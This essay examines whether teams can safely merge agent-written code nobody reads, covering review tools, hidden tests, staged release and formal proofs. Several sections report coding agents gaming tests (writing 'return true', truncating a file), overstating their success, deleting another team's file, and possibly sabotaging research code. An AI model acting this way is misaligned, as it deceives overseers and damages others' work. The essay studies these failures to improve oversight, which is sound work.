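Using both human and AI reviewers helps most if the humans don't rely on the AI. Suppose a person catches half of the serious faults and an AI reviewer catches 70 percent. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 85 percent, but if the person stops reading because the AI has already looked, they catch only 70 percent. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and didn't save them time.

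### Diagrams of what changed

A third approach is to show reviewers a change in a form they can understand quickly. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a tool that draws a map of a codebase before and after an agent's edit and highlights the parts and connections that the agent added, modified or removed. A reviewer can start with the whole system and zoom in on one component.

Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. One had asked an agent to make an Android app for people with disabilities "more robust", and saw from Rasoi's map that the agent had also removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to split a website's code into separate modules. The map showed no new modules, and the code was broken when the developer ran it.

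Such a map could help people judge whether a change fits the design. When Ruth let a slow page read directly from the payment database, the map would have shown a new line between the two, and a colleague could have objected without reading the code. But if someone changes 70 seconds to 5, the parts and connections stay the same, so the map would at most mark the payment service as modified.

Ten of the twelve developers said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding, but only two said it increased their trust in the agent. That is a good combination for someone overseeing an agent, provided the confidence is justified. The researchers didn't test what the developers understood or compare them with people who worked without the maps, and people's ratings of their own knowledge are unreliable.

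## Is it safe to delegate code changes that no human understands?

Some teams have already stopped reading the code their agents write. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes StrongDM, whose software controls who can access a customer's systems. In February 2026, the company's three-person AI team announced that people there may not write or review code. The engineers write specifications and describe how customers would use the product, then observe how well the agents' software handles those uses.

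At one point StrongDM's coding agents wrote `return true`, which passed the tests by always reporting success but did nothing useful. StrongDM now hides its descriptions of customer behaviour from the agents that write the code. It has also built replicas of services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. An AI then judges how often the software does what the customer needed.

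Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a series of steps that lead towards this way of working. By the third step, people have replaced the question "Did you read the code?" with "what context was the model missing" and how to supply it next time. Cherny put Anthropic at step 3 and said of himself, "I just hit level 4." At every step, he relies on automated review and sandboxes, closed-off environments where an agent can do little damage. He warns teams not to move up until they have good reason to trust their checks.

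The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann would give up human review if the AI could prove its code correct. In that case, he writes in *Prediction* (2025), "I'll take AI-generated code over handcrafted code".

None of them wants to merge code unchecked. They disagree with the defenders of human reading about whether other checks can replace a person who understands the change.

### The argument against

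The case for keeping such a person goes like this:

1. Delegating code changes is safe only if someone or something catches the harmful ones before they do serious damage.
2. To catch a harmful change, one has to know what the code does and what it should do.
3. Part of that knowledge is in neither the code nor the tests.
4. As agents write more of the code, fewer people have that part.
5. So delegation becomes less safe as it spreads.

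The agents of late 2026 still need checking, so one can't yet reject step 1 on the grounds that a good enough agent wouldn't. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began a new conversation on the code left by the previous one, and nobody told the agents whether their work was right. Hidden tests written by the projects' developers checked the code after every request.

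The agents completed about 95 percent of requests when they took them one at a time, but at the end of a chain the code passed all the hidden tests in only 51 percent of attempts. Only 39 percent of attempts had no failures along the way, about what one would expect if an agent fails 4.6 percent of requests, since 0.954²⁰ ≈ 0.39. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, finished 67 percent of its chains. The models were also poor judges of code. When Cuadron and Gupta asked them whether a finished implementation was correct, the models were right 53 percent of the time.

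A better objection to step 2 is that people can watch results and ignore the code. Every night the ticket agency could compare the bank's statement with its orders and flag any order with two payments. Whoever set this up wouldn't need to know how the payment service works, or even that the bank's list is slow. If an agent cut the 70-second wait to 5 seconds, the comparison would expose the mistake within a day, after about 25 double payments.

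This objection largely succeeds. Cuadron and Gupta's results also support it. Chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent when agents were told only that verification had failed and were given one chance to repair the code. And when earlier requests had passed their tests, agents' code was nearly as good to build on as the developers' own. So step 2 should require only that someone knows what ought to happen and can see what does happen. That is much less than understanding the code, but someone at the agency still has to think of double payments and know that they show up on the bank's statement and not in the agency's records.

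Some of the knowledge missing in step 3 could be written down. The bank's rule fits in one sentence, and an agent might even discover it by experiment. But a team has to record such facts before it knows which will matter, and some are rules that nobody has thought of as rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Models can evidently work out some unstated rules for themselves, though probably not a rule that only the bank knows, so step 3 applies to a shrinking part of the knowledge.

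Step 4 is the least tested. The relevant knowledge is largely about banks and customers, so people who no longer read code might have time to learn more of it. But programmers often discover such facts while fixing their own mistakes, and few would ask a bank how quickly it updates a list they had never heard of. The experiments on delegation lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show which effect is larger over several years.

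Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because agents may improve faster than checking declines:

harmful changes that get through = changes made × share that are harmful × share of those missed

Suppose a company merges 100 changes a month, 6 percent of them harmful, and its reviewers miss 30 percent of the harmful ones. Then 1.8 harmful changes get through each month. Now suppose that with agents it merges 300 changes a month and only 2 percent are harmful, but reviewers understand less and miss 60 percent of the harmful ones. Then 3.6 get through, twice as many as before, even though the harmful share is a third of what it was. That share would have to fall to 1 percent to bring the number back to 1.8. The argument shows that reviewers are missing a larger share of harmful changes, but a company would have to measure how many changes it merges and what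 share of them are harmful.

### Nobody reads what a compiler writes

People already run compiled machine code that hardly any programmer reads, and perhaps they will stop reading source code too. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a world in which "The Spec is the Code": people write an exact specification and agents produce everything else, although a human still approves the result.

Programmers have good reasons to trust compilers. The rules of a programming language define what each line must do, so they determine whether a compiler's translation is correct. Thousands of programmers also use the same compiler, and when one of them finds a fault, its makers can fix it for everybody. There is even a proof of correctness for *CompCert*, a compiler for the language C. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts its verification among the first major successes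 of its kind. The proofs took a lot of work. They are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

The first of these reasons doesn't apply to agents. If the source code specifies a 70-second wait, a compiler produces instructions that wait 70 seconds, even if customers would prefer 5. An agent asked to "make the checkout faster" has to decide how long the wait should be, and there is no set of rules for checking whether it decided correctly.

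The comparison to a compiler fits better when the request is exact. Someone who asks an agent to rewrite a tax calculation in another language, with identical results, is using it much like a compiler, and can run both versions on a million old invoices to see whether their outputs ever differ.

A compiler can also follow the rules of a language without doing what the programmer intended. For example, a programmer might add a line that overwrites a password in memory so that nobody can steal it later. If the program never reads that memory again, the rules of C allow the compiler to leave the line out. The translation is correct, but the password stays in memory. Such cases are rare enough with compilers that programmers can learn the main ones, but with agents, the gap between what someone asked for and what they meant is an everyday problem.

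Another difference is that programmers keep their source code and recompile it after every change, while people usually throw away the request they typed to an agent, and the next agent works on the code. For the comparison to hold, teams would have to keep their specifications up to date, which they have rarely managed with other documents.

### Checking code takes judgement

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike distinguishes crisp tasks, whose results are easy to check, from fuzzy ones, whose results aren't. Programming contests are crisp because a machine marks the entries. Not all programming is crisp, but much of the optimism about unread code depends on treating it as if it were.

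Some people in AI safety counter that checking real code against its specification is itself a fuzzy task. A specification may require a payment page to be fast and secure without stating how much speed to sacrifice for security. Programmers discover such questions only while writing the code, and answering them changes the specification. Someone then has to judge whether the code does what the specification means, which no tool can settle by comparing the two texts.

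A team corrects only the faults that show up in what it measures, so letting the agent make mistakes and then correcting them, as Cherny's approach suggests, would leave the other faults in place. At the ticket agency, customers complain about a long wait the same day, but may not notice a second payment until their next bank statement. An agent that kept improving the service in response to complaints would probably end up choosing the five-second wait.

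Agents' own reports don't make up for the lack of human understanding. Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, used an AI judge to review records of real coding sessions. The judge found agents overstating their success in 34.7 percent of the sessions in one collection and 5.7 percent of the sessions from Transluce's own staff.

The argument is convincing about specifications, but it doesn't show that people have to read the code. The instruction "wait 5 seconds" is clear to anyone who reads it. AI reviewers also now find many ordinary bugs that human reviewers miss. The agency needs someone who knows what the wait is for, and that person could do the job from a one-line summary of the change.

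### Tests, and agents that cheat on them

A test checks only what its writer thought of. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 4,487 solutions that AI agents had written for tasks in five coding benchmarks. Each solution had passed all of its task's tests. A language model looked for requirements that each solution might break and wrote new tests for them. The researchers kept only tests that the benchmark's own correct solution passed, and a second model removed tests that demanded more than the task did. Of the 4,487 solutions, 34.4 percent failed at least one of the remaining tests. Some of these failures may be debatable because models wrote and screened the tests, but anyone can rerun them.

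Some of the failures were oversights, and others were cheating. In one task, a test checked that one compressed file was smaller than another. An agent met this requirement by cutting the end off the first file, which made the file invalid.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the agent satisfies the check without doing the job. The security company Gray Swan measures how often it happens on ordinary tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* results, which cover 20 models and 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8 percent. In one cheat Faisal describes, an agent that had to free space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

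So the choice of model matters a great deal. But even an agent with the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 percent, would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks if those tasks were as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios.

The rate of cheating also depends on what agents know about the check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33 percent cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Later agents also read the accepted work in a codebase, so one merged cheat might encourage more, although Vaid's agents shared a list of submissions rather than a codebase.

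Longer programs seem to make the problem worse. SpecBench compares how well agents' programs do on tests the agents can use and on hidden tests. The 90th-percentile gap between the two grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. Most of this came from features that worked alone but failed together, or from unusual inputs, rather than from deliberate tricks. METR likewise found that at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate. Newer models generally cheat less on a given test, but people also give them longer and harder work.

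Hidden tests like StrongDM's are a good defence against cheating, but they don't help catch mistakes that depend on a fact the test writers never knew. The five-second wait would pass the agency's tests whether or not the agent could see them. A more faithful replica of the bank would catch the mistake, but somebody would have to know about the delay to build it in.

### Releasing slowly and going back

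If tests can't catch a harmful change, a company can release it to a few customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This works well for failures that are obvious right away. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A trial on a few thousand of them would very probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

The case also shows two weaknesses of relying on undoing a change. Shaw points out that CrowdStrike found the flaw and sent out a fix within hours, but people had to restart many of the computers by hand, so the disruption lasted for days. The second weakness is that the update was a data file, and the company hadn't treated new data as carefully as its last code release, which it had validated in February. If the ticket agency keeps its 70 in a settings file, as many companies would, a rule about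 checking code changes might not apply to it.

The agency would probably miss the problem with the five-second wait in a trial on one percent of customers, and would then extend the change to everyone. If it found out a month later, it could restore the old wait in a minute, which would prevent further double payments but not refund the roughly 750 customers who had already paid twice. A gradual release helps here only if the agency also compares orders and payments every night, which again depends on someone having thought of it.

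### Specifications and proofs

A specification with the rule "charge each order at most once" wouldn't stop the change either. The agent may know that the bank discards duplicates and conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that a quick second charge is harmless. Adding the rule "never repeat a charge until the first is certain to be on the bank's list, which currently means waiting 60 seconds" would stop it. A specification therefore prevents the mistake to the extent that it includes the fact missing from the code.

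Formal verification goes further by having a machine check a proof that the program has the stated property for every possible input. Until recently, this took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

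The proofs build on fuzzing, in which a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Fuzzing can try only some of the possible inputs, but for 239 such test programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes a project that took a billion lines of Rocq, a language for proofs. Nobody will ever read all of them, and nobody has to. Kleppmann notes that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof. Proofs are therefore the clearest example of text that people can safely leave unread, provided they understand what is being proved.

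These proofs cover a fairly narrow property. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they show a program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. This is valuable because attackers often break in through memory errors. But a payment service that charges a customer twice can also exit normally, and a proof of this kind would hold for both the five-second wait and the 70-second one.

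The agency could ask for a proof of the property it cares about, that nobody pays twice. Let *W* be the wait and *L* the time the bank takes to list a charge, both in seconds. The bank recognises a repeated charge if

*W* ≥ *L*

If the agency's model of the bank allows *L* to be anything up to 60, there is a valid proof that *W* = 70 is safe, but none for *W* = 5. But if an agent builds the model from the simulated bank in the tests, where *L* is always 0, it can prove that 5 seconds is safe. The proof checker would correctly accept this proof, because the proof is about a bank that lists charges at once.

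Writing the model can also bring out something that everyone had missed. Suppose the first request takes *d* seconds to reach the bank, perhaps because of a network fault. The bank may then list it as late as *d* + 60 seconds after the agency sent it, so the agency needs

*W* ≥ *d* + 60

With a wait of 70 seconds, this holds only if *d* is at most 10 (ignoring how long the service waits for a reply before it starts counting). The old wait was therefore less safe than the team thought. A programmer could have noticed this by reading the code, but nobody can finish the proof without limiting *d* or changing the design.

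*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a real case of this benefit. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 turn an Anthropic toolkit's code into formal models, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't yet show that the code is correct, because the hard part is now choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with this, but the two versions of the agency's bank suggest they are right.

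Also, a proof about some parts of a system does not cover the rest. SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, so a fault in it could let someone fake a result. Two companies worked together to formally verify its core components. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the system could still contain a bug because the proofs established strong properties for only certain parts of it.

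### Which changes a team can leave unread

Shaw argues that developers should decide, for each use of a program, how much confidence they need. They need more as the consequences of failure grow, and as it becomes less likely that a person will notice trouble and step in. The same approach works for single changes. The two things to ask are how easily the team could undo the effects of a mistake, and how easily it could tell that there was one:

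| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Speeding up an internal sales report | Changing the order of search results |
| **Hard to undo** | Moving old orders to a new database and deleting the originals | Shortening the 70-second wait |

The team can compare the faster sales report with the old one, so nobody needs to read the code that produces it. The agency can switch back to the old order of search results if ticket sales fall, and would lose only a little money, so it doesn't matter that nobody can prove which order is right. The team can also delegate the move to a new database, as long as it compares every record before deleting anything. Only the last change needs someone who understands payments.

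Teams can also make a change easier to undo or easier to check. If the agency keeps the old orders for three months, it can undo a bad move. If it compares payments with orders every night, it can easily check a shorter wait, and a refund the next morning undoes most of the harm. Setting up the nightly comparison is often a better use of an expert's afternoon than reading code, because it will also catch the next agent's mistake.

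Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7 percent of the incidents as harmless, 38.1 percent as minor, recoverable losses, 17.1 percent as taking real effort to put right, and 3.4 percent as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved, so these numbers can't show how often agents do damage. They do suggest that people can usually recover when something goes wrong, but that the exceptions are too common to ignore.

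A mistake also becomes harder to undo as later changes build on it. Cuadron and Gupta found that Claude Opus 5 completed 95.8 percent of requests when nothing the requests built on was broken, but 61.1 percent when three or more earlier requests had failed. After a few months of unread changes, a team may have to undo 50 of them to undo one. The top row of the table is therefore safe to delegate only if mistakes are discovered fairly soon.

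### AI developers' own research code

Code for AI research may not belong in the top row, even though an experiment has no customers and researchers can run it again. People act on the results, and those actions can be much harder to undo than a change to the code.

Suppose researchers are testing a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. They measure how much of the gap between the two the method closes:

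share of the gap closed = (score with the method − weak model's score) / (strong model's full score − weak model's score)

Suppose a weak model scores 60 out of 100, a strong model could score 80 with perfect training, and a new method gets the strong model to 65. The method has closed a quarter of the gap. But if an agent wrote the scoring code, and the code counts blank answers as correct, the result can be wrong. If the method makes the strong model leave 10 questions blank while it answers 65 correctly, the score becomes 75 and the method appears to close three quarters of the gap. The tests still pass because they only check that the program processes the answers and produces a number.

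Researchers would probably look hard for a bug if the method had scored 55. They are less likely to look when a result is good news, so errors that make a method look better tend to go uncorrected. In ordinary software, customers eventually run into the mistake. A safety result may have no such test before a developer relies on it to release a model. If other people can download the model, nobody can recall all the copies.

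Nobody can predict a trained model's behavior just by reading the code that trained it, so researchers have to run experiments. Understanding the code lets them check whether an experiment measured what they think it did.

They could check part of this without reading any code. If they give the scoring program 100 answers, with 60 right and 10 blank, it should report 60. They could also have someone write a second scoring program and compare the results. If each program had a 10 percent chance of a serious error and the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1 percent of the time. But if the same model writes both programs, it may misunderstand blank answers in the same way twice, and the chance that both are wrong could be close to 10 percent. Stanford Law School's article makes this criticism of StrongDM, where AI both writes the software and judges it.

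A model that sabotaged research code would be harder to catch than one that made honest mistakes, because it could choose faults that the usual checks miss.

Requiring people to understand all research code would slow a laboratory considerably, and laboratories in a race have a strong reason to refuse. A narrower rule would slow them much less. Agents could write the code that prepares data, schedules runs and draws graphs. A researcher who knows what the experiment is for would read the code that turns answers into a score, and calculate a few scores by hand.
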